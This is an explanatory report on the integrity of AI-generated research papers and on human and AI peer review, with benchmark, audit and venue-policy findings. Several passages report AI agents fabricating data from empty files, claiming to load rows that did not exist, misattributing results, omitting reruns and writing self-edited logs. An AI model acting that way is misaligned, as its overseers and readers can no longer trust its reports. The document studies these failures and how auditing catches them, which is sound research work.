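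*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when data is missing. Seven models were given three tasks with empty data files, and every model generated synthetic data each time instead of stopping. One file had column headings for machine sensors but no readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from it, gave average vibration and temperature, and wrote a maintenance schedule.

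The models differed in whether they disclosed the substitution. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the models to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data as often as before. These results show that the mix of invented and misattributed numbers can depend heavily on the task. The rates don't measure how often models invent numbers in ordinary research, because the researchers designed the tasks so that stopping was the only correct response.

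### A second judge passed twice as many papers

The figure of 114 integrity failures out of 135 comes from one judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubrics. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Opus 5.5 passed twelve, including five of those six.

The failure rate in this sample was therefore 80% with one judge and 60% with the other. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates across the full benchmark, Opus 5.5 would fail about 84 of the 135 papers instead of 114. This is a rough estimate because the 30 papers were not a simple random sample. The failure rate depends on the judge, but a majority of papers would fail with either one.

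On average, Opus 5.5 failed only 5.4 percentage points fewer integrity items per paper than GPT-6 Astra, but under strict grading one changed item can reverse the verdict on a whole paper. Opus 5.5 also graded most of the 30 papers only once, while GPT-6 Astra graded them four times. When Lee and colleagues had both judges grade the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of papers and Opus 5.5 for 69.2%. Some of Opus 5.5's extra passes could therefore be noise. If each judge had been equally likely to be the more lenient one on a given paper, a split of seven to one or more extreme would occur about 7% of the time.

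Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's models, which include Opus 5.5 itself, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. Both judges ranked the groups in the same order, with the fewest failures for OpenAI's models, then Anthropic's, then the openly available ones. Nobody has checked the items on which the judges disagreed, so the stricter judge may have been right or raised false alarms.

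The judges in MLR-Bench disagreed even more. For papers by the benchmark's own agent running o4-mini, Gemini gave an average overall score of 2.2 out of 10 and Claude gave 5.7. For papers by The AI Scientist-v2 on the same tasks, Gemini gave 5.0 and Claude gave 3.5, so which system scored higher depended on the judge.

### Is a misattributed number less harmful than an invented one?

A misattributed number can harm someone who relies on it as much as a fabricated one, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat fabrication as a question of intent and misattribution as one of record-keeping. The fidelity of 0.9992 reported for the proposed quantum method is actually the baseline's result, so an engineer who adopts the method because of that number has no better reason than if it had been invented. A misattributed number can also be harder to catch, because an auditor who searches the files for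 it will find it.

The distinction matters more for fixing an error than for finding it. If an agent copied the wrong value, the right one may still be in the files, in which case a person can correct the paper without running anything. If the agent invented the number, someone has to run the experiment. The cause also affects how a developer should fix the system, because better-organised results files won't help if the experiment never ran.

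Readers also need to know whether the errors favour the proposed method. Careless copying should make a method look worse about as often as better. If the wrong value is usually the more flattering one, as when a paper presents the best of three seeds as their average, the misattribution has the same effect as selective reporting, whatever caused it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 47 numbers made the results look better, but this could be checked wherever the files contain the correct value.

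One recommendation for preventing copying errors is to take a paper's numbers directly from labelled results files. Miyai and colleagues did this for the ablation tables in Jr. AI Scientist and found that it considerably reduced such errors. A program can still insert the wrong entry, so someone has to check the text against the source. Experiment-tracking software already records the settings, code version and scores of each run. But according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), nothing in this software forces anyone to compare that record with the paper.

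## Why do human and AI reviewers miss these faults?

A reader needs the agent's files to trace a number to its source, and reviewers seldom have them. But reviewers also miss many faults that are visible in the text. Medical journals found this out by planting errors in papers long before AI systems wrote any.

### Errors planted in medical papers

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names did no better, and neither did those who had to sign their reports.

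Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each received the same three papers, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some were trained between papers, in person or with a self-study package, but it made little difference. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so the averages are precise.

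These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One reviewer from a BMJ experiment that planted eight errors in a paper wrote to Times Higher Education and described listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted.

But early stopping can't explain the results for reviewers who did not recommend rejection. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that favours one group. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

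Journals use several reviewers partly because any one of them may miss an error. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of noticing a given error, the chance of at least one noticing it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same difficult ones.

### How often do two committees agree?

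At NeurIPS 2021, the organisers gave 10% of submissions to two separate committees, without telling either that another was reading the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the outcomes for 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

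Much of this disagreement concerned taste or borderline cases. When the organisers asked committee leaders about the split decisions, the leaders said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers for what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted each of them. In an ordinary year, only one committee would have read each paper.

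The experiment shows how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper, even at a selective conference. Zochi's single acceptance at ACL, which is about as selective as NeurIPS, may be partly due to luck in which reviewers it got. The experiment can't show how many faults both committees missed. If neither noticed that test data had leaked into training, both may have accepted the paper, and the decision would count as consistent.

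### Mistakes in accepted machine-learning papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to build a program that looks for mistakes in published papers. The program checks only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and does not assess the choice of experiments. In 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

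The researchers checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, and the program found 60% of them. Together, these figures suggest that the average paper contains about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the hand-checked flags all came from papers where the program had flagged something potentially serious.

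Most of the mistakes were minor, but the program raised at least one potentially serious flag in 23.8% of the papers from ICLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 36.0% of those from TMLR. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it contained about 300,000. The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Language models may have helped produce some of the recent papers, but ICLR papers already averaged 4.1 mistakes in 2018, when no model could write a paper.

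### Are human papers just as flawed?

Human papers have faults too, as defenders of automated research can fairly object. The counts above support this objection, and they are a reason not to treat acceptance by human reviewers as proof that a paper is sound. But they don't show that human papers are as unreliable as the AI-generated ones in the audits.

The two kinds of evidence measure different things. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues looked for mistakes in the text, and most of those they found would not change the paper's conclusions. The auditors of AI-generated papers compared the text with code and logs, and often found that an experiment hadn't tested the stated idea. Nobody knows how many accepted human papers would fail that check. The auditors' instructions also raised the counts for AI-generated papers, since the FARS reviewers, for example, were told not to assume good faith.

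A fair comparison would use human and AI-generated papers on similar questions, all taken from the same stage, such as every finished draft or every submission. The same auditors would check both groups for the same faults, using each paper's code and logs but without knowing who wrote it. No published study appears to have done this. It would be difficult because many researchers don't keep complete logs, and those willing to share them are probably more careful than average.

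An easier test would be to run the same text checker on the AI-generated and human papers. It would compare only visible mistakes, but it would show whether the AI-generated papers contain more of them.

### Faults outside the PDF, and little time to look

Reviewers in the medical trials missed about two thirds of the major errors, even though all the errors were in the text. Many of the worst faults in AI-generated papers don't appear in the text. For example, the test data leak in Sakana AI's workshop paper was visible only in the code.

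Even when authors supply code, AI reviewers may examine it more closely than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. One scientist thought that the human reviewers of a paper were very good, and that the AI reviewers did better only at checking the code.

Reviewers have little time for such work. In the BMJ training trial, they spent an average of just under two hours on each paper, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Machine-learning conferences also need far more reviews than they used to. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to more than 19,000 in 2026, when reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. At two hours each,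 those reviews would take one person about 76 years of full-time work.

NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its first consistency experiment in 2014 and its second in 2021, yet the two committees disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014. More submissions therefore don't necessarily make decisions more arbitrary. But neither experiment measured how well the committees found errors, and both committees could have become worse at this without disagreeing more.

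### Good writing as a sign of careful work

Reviewers with little time rely on shortcuts, such as judging a paper by the quality of its writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this shortcut had stopped working. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those written with help from a language model. They then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

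Among papers with no sign of language model use, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

The study measured quality by the reviewers' own judgement, and on average they were less favourable to the most complex papers written with AI help. The result therefore doesn't show that polished text fools reviewers, as is sometimes claimed. The harm is the extra work for reviewers, who could once use careful writing as a rough sign of careful research and now have to examine the research itself, with no more time to do it.

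The study concerns people who used language models to help with writing, so it is only indirect evidence about fully AI-generated papers. Its detection method is imperfect, and the researchers don't claim that the models caused the change. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) separately analyzes 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that using a language model is not simply a sign of worse scholarship.

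### Choosing the most convincing draft

The operators of an automated research system can have it write many drafts and submit the best, so the faults that remain are the ones they can't see.

People chose Sakana AI's successful workshop paper from 24 drafts. Suppose a system writes that many drafts, each with an 80% chance of containing a visible fault and, independently, a 50% chance of containing a fault that only the code would reveal. The chance that at least one draft has no visible fault is 1 − 0.8²⁴, or about 99.5%. If a person selects and submits such a draft, it still has a 50% chance of containing a hidden fault.

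Choosing drafts for their impressive results can also raise the chance of picking a faulty one, because some hidden faults make results look better. Suppose test data has leaked in half of all drafts, and 60% of the leaky drafts report an impressive result, compared with 20% of the sound ones. Then 30% of all drafts are impressive and leaky and 10% are impressive and sound, so someone who picks at random among the impressive drafts will pick a leaky one three times out of four.

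These numbers are invented, but something similar happened with Jr. AI Scientist. An AI reviewer preferred two drafts to the one the developers chose, even though those two contained more false claims.

Selecting clean drafts may do less harm in practice than in the example. If careless text tends to come with careless code, choosing a clean draft also removes some hidden faults. People can also look for hidden faults directly. Yamada and colleagues checked whether the code correctly implemented the idea before they submitted a paper, but they missed the leaked test data.

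### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues mathematically model what happens when many authors aim mainly at acceptance. In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily visible signs such as presentation and a familiar structure. Over time, authors and reviewers move towards whichever choice currently benefits them more.

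In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1 and exploratory research 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. If y is the share of proxy reviews, an author's expected gain from choosing acceptance-oriented research instead is

(0.45 + 0.2y − 0.1) − (0.65 − 0.2y − 0.2) = 0.4y − 0.1.

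This is positive once y exceeds 25%, so authors begin to switch to acceptance-oriented papers while most reviews are still careful. These papers add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, proxy assessment becomes the better choice for reviewers.

The field therefore tends towards one of two stable states, depending on where it starts. Either everyone does exploratory research and reviews carefully, or everyone aims for acceptance and reviews by proxy. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts would not differ. But in the example, an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6, so the average value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second.

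The model assumes that loss. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the second state would be better, at 0.78, and authors and reviewers would behave as before. The model shows how a harmful state could sustain itself, but provides no evidence that any conference is in one.

The result changes if an author can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes. Even if every reviewer is careful, the two acceptance-oriented papers then give a return of 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for the exploratory paper.

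The model doesn't include choosing among drafts, which could change its result. With careful reviewers, exploratory research has the advantage only while fewer than 55% of acceptance-oriented papers are accepted. If authors could raise that rate from 45% to above 55% by submitting the most convincing of many drafts, careful reviewing would no longer be enough to keep them doing exploratory work.

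### Sakana AI's reviewer: human accuracy, opposite mistakes

AI reviewers can read every submission within hours, so lack of time would not limit them. Yamada and colleagues tested the one built into The AI Scientist on ICLR papers with known decisions. On papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 0.66. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human-accepted papers that the AI reviewer also accepted and the share of human-rejected papers that it also rejected.

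The human figure was 0.66 too, but it came from different mistakes.

| Reviewer | Accepted, of papers that people accepted | Accepted, of papers that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 83% | 52% |
| People, NeurIPS 2021 experiment | 48% | 17% |

The two rows cover different papers from different conferences. The human row comes from the NeurIPS consistency experiment and uses one committee's decisions as the standard for the other's. The comparison is therefore rough, but the AI reviewer was clearly more lenient.

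This leniency matters most when good papers are scarce. If human reviewers accept 32 of a conference's 100 submissions, an AI reviewer with these rates would accept about 27 of those 32 and about 35 of the 68 rejected papers, so more than half of the papers it accepted would be ones that people had rejected. An automated research system that uses such a reviewer to judge its own drafts will approve many weak ones. Liu and colleagues report that the BadScientist study found that AI reviewers can give passing scores to fabricated papers, sometimes while raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

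A newer tool, AIPR, agrees more closely with human decisions. Georgantas, who developed it, tested it on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). The conference had rejected half of the submissions overall, but 90% of the fifth or so with the lowest AIPR scores and 18% of those with the highest. A one-paragraph prompt to the same language model worked almost as well as the full system.

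Such a score could help a conference spot weak papers early, but it doesn't test for hidden faults. In AIPR's formula, novelty and applicability make up about 70% of the overall score and rigour about 17%, so a paper that loses 30 points for rigour loses only about five overall. Also, if developers judge a tool by how well it agrees with human decisions, it can score well while missing the faults people miss.

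### Errors planted for AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) repeated the medical journals' method with AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then gave the papers to eleven systems. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning found the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93.

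This is a much higher share than the BMJ reviewers found, although the papers and errors were different. The models found nearly all of the first set of planted errors, so Litvak replaced it with a harder set. The 71% therefore depends on how difficult the errors were and isn't a general detection rate.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, the study had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions, along with details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and kept only the ones that worked. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them, so they probably share a weakness.

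Human reviewers have the same weakness. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* summarises an earlier study in which reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected. Several of the worst faults in AI-generated papers are also omissions, such as reruns the agent didn't mention or a dataset it replaced without saying so. To find an omission, a reader has to think of what the paper should have included, because there may be no false sentence to notice.

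Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and only a small share matched planted errors. Some of the others may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but an editor would have to read them all to find out.

### Detection and false alarms in the Cambridge benchmark

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, calculations, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between methods and results. Twelve systems reviewed the altered papers and clean copies. The researchers tested some systems with two prompts, first a one-sentence request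 for a referee report and then a long prompt with detailed instructions for each kind of check.

| Errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
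| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The prompt made a large difference, and models did not always use the tools they had. Claude Code could run programs and download cited papers. On the astrophysics papers with the short prompt, it only read each PDF and wrote a review. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations and found 91% of the planted numerical errors, but it never downloaded a cited paper and found only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, has to retrieve the cited papers. On the astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the citation errors and 71% of all errors.

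Two small, publicly available models that other developers had built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. A conference that adopted one to save money would get reviews that look normal but miss nearly all the errors.

The researchers counted how many of each system's objections to the clean copies were clearly false. In astrophysics, the share was below 9% for every system except the two small models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for most systems, but ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% for the three language models with the long prompt. Objections to the mathematics were false most often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Only 3% of general objections were false. An editor should have a person check a mathematical objection before acting on it.

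Language models also did most of the grading, and the blind human check covered the detections in only one paper. A more basic limit is that the benchmark planted errors only in the text and didn't cover missing controls or whether the experiments were adequate. Even an 81% detection rate therefore gives little reassurance that an experiment that never tested the stated idea would be caught.

### AI reviews at a real conference

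AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on its 2026 submissions. All 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system checked each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could search the web and run calculations, but its input was the PDF. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper, and gave no scores or recommendations.

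Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and put too much weight on minor issues. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

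The survey collected opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from the AI system. Nobody checked whether the errors identified in the AI reviews were real, so the survey can't show how many faults those reviews found or missed.

Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. That may be because the human reviewers had already found the main problems, or because the important points were hard to pick out. Respondents complained that the reviews were too long and didn't separate serious issues from trivial ones. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had difficulty picking out the important points in AI reviews of their own papers.

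## What does checking more than the paper add, and what does it cost?

Luo and colleagues, who ran the four bias experiments, also measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the run artifacts as well as the paper. The latest results appeared in PNAS in October 2026.

### The same auditor, with and without logs and code

The auditor was a language model that had to decide whether a research project contained a particular fault. It received the task description, the finished paper and a list of signs of that fault, and in one of the two conditions it also received the full logs and code. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right about half the time.

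From the paper alone, Luo and colleagues found, the auditor was right in 53.7% of cases. With the logs and code, it was right in 81.5%. They also give F1 scores, which combine missed faults and false alarms, of 0.42 and 0.81. If the auditor flags a share t of the faulty projects and a share f of the sound ones, then

accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

Solving these for the paper alone gives t ≈ 0.34 and f ≈ 0.26, so the auditor found about a third of the faults and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects. When it also had the logs and code, t ≈ 0.79 and f ≈ 0.16, so it still missed about a fifth of the faults and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the sound projects.

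False alarms are a bigger problem than that rate suggests, because the auditor knew which fault to look for. Someone checking a real paper doesn't, and would have to run all five of the study's checks. If each check independently had a 16% chance of a false alarm, a sound project would be wrongly flagged at least once 58% of the time. A flag from such an auditor is therefore a good reason to inspect a paper, but not to reject it.

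### How Luo and colleagues made the test cases

Some of the faults occurred while the two systems under study were working normally. Others were rare or absent, so the researchers planted them. To create data leakage, they changed a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match.

The 2025 version of the study tested four faults, with 200 projects for each, and Luo and colleagues give separate results for them.

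| Fault | Faulty cases | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | Arose naturally | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Post-hoc selection | Arose naturally | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Data leakage | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |

Logs and code helped more with the planted faults, where accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points, than with the natural ones, where it rose by 15 and 16.5. The study's design may partly explain this. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs of the leaky projects, but not the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no sign of the leak, and an auditor reading them could only guess. Real leaks can also be invisible in the paper, as Sakana AI's workshop paper showed, but the results on natural faults are a safer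 guide to what an auditor would gain in practice.

The 2026 version added a fifth fault, replacing or altering a dataset without disclosing it, with both natural and planted cases. Its overall accuracy with logs and code was higher than the 74.0% in 2025, mostly because the false alarm rate was higher in 2025, at 30%.

Neither version shows whether the logs or the code helped more. The 2025 version credits the logs with a large improvement and the code with a further one, but the auditor always received both. This matters to a conference deciding what to ask authors for, since many already share code but few share logs.

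The 2025 auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model even then, so a current model might do considerably better. Luo and colleagues describe their tool as a set of prompts for finding known faults, not a general auditor.

### An editor questions ten authors

An editor can also learn about a paper by talking to the people who submitted it. Nihar Shah, who worked on the auditing experiment, is also a co-editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research). He tried this in August 2026 and described the results in the journal's blog post "Asking authors about their own papers". A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), describes the post in detail.

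Shah informally picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review, and invited the authors to a call. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one didn't turn up. The other seven papers came from authors who included students, university teachers and independent researchers. Shah asked them basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then harder ones about technical expressions and the design of the experiments.

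For three papers, the authors couldn't answer the basic questions. Two seemed to understand almost nothing of the content, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several results claimed in its abstract. Each was the paper's only author, so no co-author could have known the answers. For three other papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. Only one paper's author answered everything.

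That paper also had a major error in one of its main conclusions. Shah found the error by reading the paper, and the author then acknowledged it. TMLR rejected all ten papers and allowed only this one to be resubmitted after correction. Its author understood the work and was still wrong, so a good interview can't replace checking the evidence.

The trial doesn't show how many of TMLR's authors would fail such questions, because all ten papers Shah asked about had been set aside for rejection. It also doesn't establish that AI systems wrote the papers. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers that the detection tool Pangram rated as 100% AI-generated, but that rating doesn't show how the papers were written.

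### An exam on one's own paper

Shah and three colleagues have also tried to automate the interview. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) tested a supervised exam in which a language model writes questions about a paper and grades the answers. Authors have to pick the correct version of a reported fact, explain a choice that the paper doesn't justify, define a concept it takes for granted, and name a condition under which the method would fail.

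Thirty-one researchers, most of them PhD students, answered eight questions on a paper of their own and eight on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to 机器之心, the figure was about 60% for the multiple-choice questions, which participants could answer by searching the PDF, and 93% without them. One participant had asked an AI system to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, but scored 1.3 out of 100 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

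The exam is not ready for use in deciding individual cases. 机器之心 also reports a lowest error rate of about 20%, which would mean misjudging one genuine author in five. Some participants complained that the grader was too rigid or that they couldn't tell how much detail to give. Payan and colleagues warn against treating a failed answer as proof of a violation, since an author may struggle with a part of the paper that a co-author wrote. They also note that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence.

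### What if the author is an AI system?

Neither study questioned an AI system, and there are good reasons to expect questioning to reveal less about an AI system than about a person. A person who can't explain a paper probably didn't do the work, but a language model can explain almost any paper it is given, including one it had no part in. The model may also be answering in a new session, with the text and the files but no record of why it made its choices in an earlier one.

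These systems also produce fluent explanations when there is nothing to explain. Jr. AI Scientist gave a scientific explanation for two identical rows in a table when the experiment had run the same method twice. An interviewer who asked about those rows might have received the same explanation.

Questions are more useful when the answer is a file or a new result rather than an explanation. An editor could ask the system to identify the file that contains a reported accuracy, or to rerun the experiment with a new random seed while someone watches. A wrong file or a different result would expose a fault, however good the accompanying prose. But the editor would then be auditing the artifacts, using the system to help find them.

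It also makes sense to question the people who submit a paper, because their answers can show whether anyone is able to take responsibility for it. For Zochi's conference paper, Intology's staff answered the reviewers' questions, so the reviewers learned what the staff understood. This is somewhat useful because people who understand a paper can find its errors, but it doesn't show that the staff looked for any.

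### Machine hours and expert hours

Checking can be much faster than writing when a machine does both. Lee and colleagues report in *Into the Unknown* that nine agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 papers and an automated judge took 63 hours to grade them. That is about 14 hours to write each paper and 28 minutes to grade it. The judge graded each paper four times. If the 63 hours covered only one round, all four would have taken about 252 hours, still far less than the writing.

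These figures don't include the scientists' work on the rubrics. In this benchmark, one rubric covered nine papers on the same problem. A conference would need a new rubric for almost every submission, because each addresses a different problem.

Checks by people take hours per paper.

| Check | Time per paper |
|---|---|
| Automated grading against a rubric, *Into the Unknown* | About 28 minutes |
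| Ordinary peer review in a trial at the medical journal BMJ | Just under 2 hours |
| An expert's search for the source of an AI-generated idea | Often more than 1 hour |
| Shah's reading and interviews at TMLR | About 2.5 to 3 hours |

The last row comes from Shah's estimate of 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, although he used a language model to help him understand them. At that rate, interviewing authors about all 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would take one person about 24 to 31 years of full-time work. None of these human checks included reading the code and logs, which would take more time.

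Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this imbalance has disabled an old filter. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much skill and time that few people would produce a worthless one. AI systems have removed most of that work, but anyone verifying a paper still has to reconstruct its argument from the prose. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, each of which needs its own check.

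The last step is less convincing, because accuracy is harder to achieve than scale. A program can check thousands of papers at once, and AAAI produced nearly 23,000 AI reviews in less than a day. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two thirds. Models that accept nearly every paper filter out very little, though comparing their acceptance rates with the conference's is fair only if the 137 papers were typical submissions.

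### Could a venue check only some papers?

A cheaper policy is to audit a random sample. The model by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how large that sample would have to be. In its main example, an author's gain from writing for acceptance instead of exploring is 0.4y − 0.1, where y is the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs. Liu and colleagues then add careful audits of a share a of submissions, which changes the gain to

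0.4(1 − a)y − 0.1.

If all the other reviews are superficial, y is 1, and the gain is negative only when a is above 75%. A reward worth 0.1 for exploratory work that holds up under checking would lower that threshold to 50%. Either would be very expensive with human auditors.

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that an author caught by an audit loses only a better chance of acceptance. A venue that also punished serious faults could deter authors with fewer audits if the auditors were rarely wrong. With false alarms on one sound project in six, automatic punishment would hit many honest authors.

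### What venues require

Major venues agree that an AI system can't be an author. Payan and colleagues surveyed the policies of about twenty conferences, publishers and professional bodies, and found that the people named on a paper are responsible for all of it. Agents4Science deliberately made an exception by requiring an AI first author.

Most venues also require authors to disclose substantial AI use. In 2026, ICLR asked for this for both ideas and writing. It rejected papers without full review if they used language models extensively without disclosure or contained invented references. Invented references are the easiest kind of fault to confirm, but checking them still took a lot of work. Organisers checked the references by hand, at least three people examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal, according to ICLR (2026).

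NeurIPS goes further for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026, authors could use AI to help with the research, but they had to write the text themselves and could use AI on it only for copy-editing and similar changes. They also had to state how they had used AI. The limit on AI writing is difficult to enforce. The AI-text detector Pangram rated 273 of the 971 submissions as 100% AI-generated, but changing one setting cut the share of papers rated 90% or higher from 42.7% to 12.7%, 机器之心 reports.

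The same article describes two other approaches. The preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for every author of a paper with clear evidence that nobody had checked a language model's output, such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot remark. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. TMLR, whose submissions had tripled in a year, limited people who submit only single-author papers to two submissions a year. It also adds an AI review of whether the evidence supports the claims, but an editor makes the decision.

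Rules about the evidence itself are much weaker. The most important of TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* is that accurate and convincing evidence must support the claims. However, the journal's guidance says only that authors "may" upload code with the final version of an accepted paper, though TMLR may expand this over time. ICLR and NeurIPS also leave code optional. The policies that Payan and colleagues summarise forbid fabricated data, but the summary mentions no requirement to submit logs of an AI system's runs.

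Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code for research done by AI systems. Their results support this, since the auditor did little better than guessing without them. They acknowledge the storage costs and the difficulty with proprietary systems, whose owners may not want to publish every prompt and intermediate step. A venue could let auditors read the logs in confidence, but it would still depend on authors to disclose that an AI system did the work, and authors who expect an audit have a reason to hide it.

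### What the logs can leave out

An agent that keeps its own log can omit a failed run, overwrite a file or describe a step it never took. Almost all the papers in *Into the Unknown* came with inadequate files or records. A record made automatically by software that the agent can't change would be more reliable, but it still wouldn't include anything done on another machine.

Complete logs can also faithfully record a result that a script made up, so an auditor has to read the code as well.

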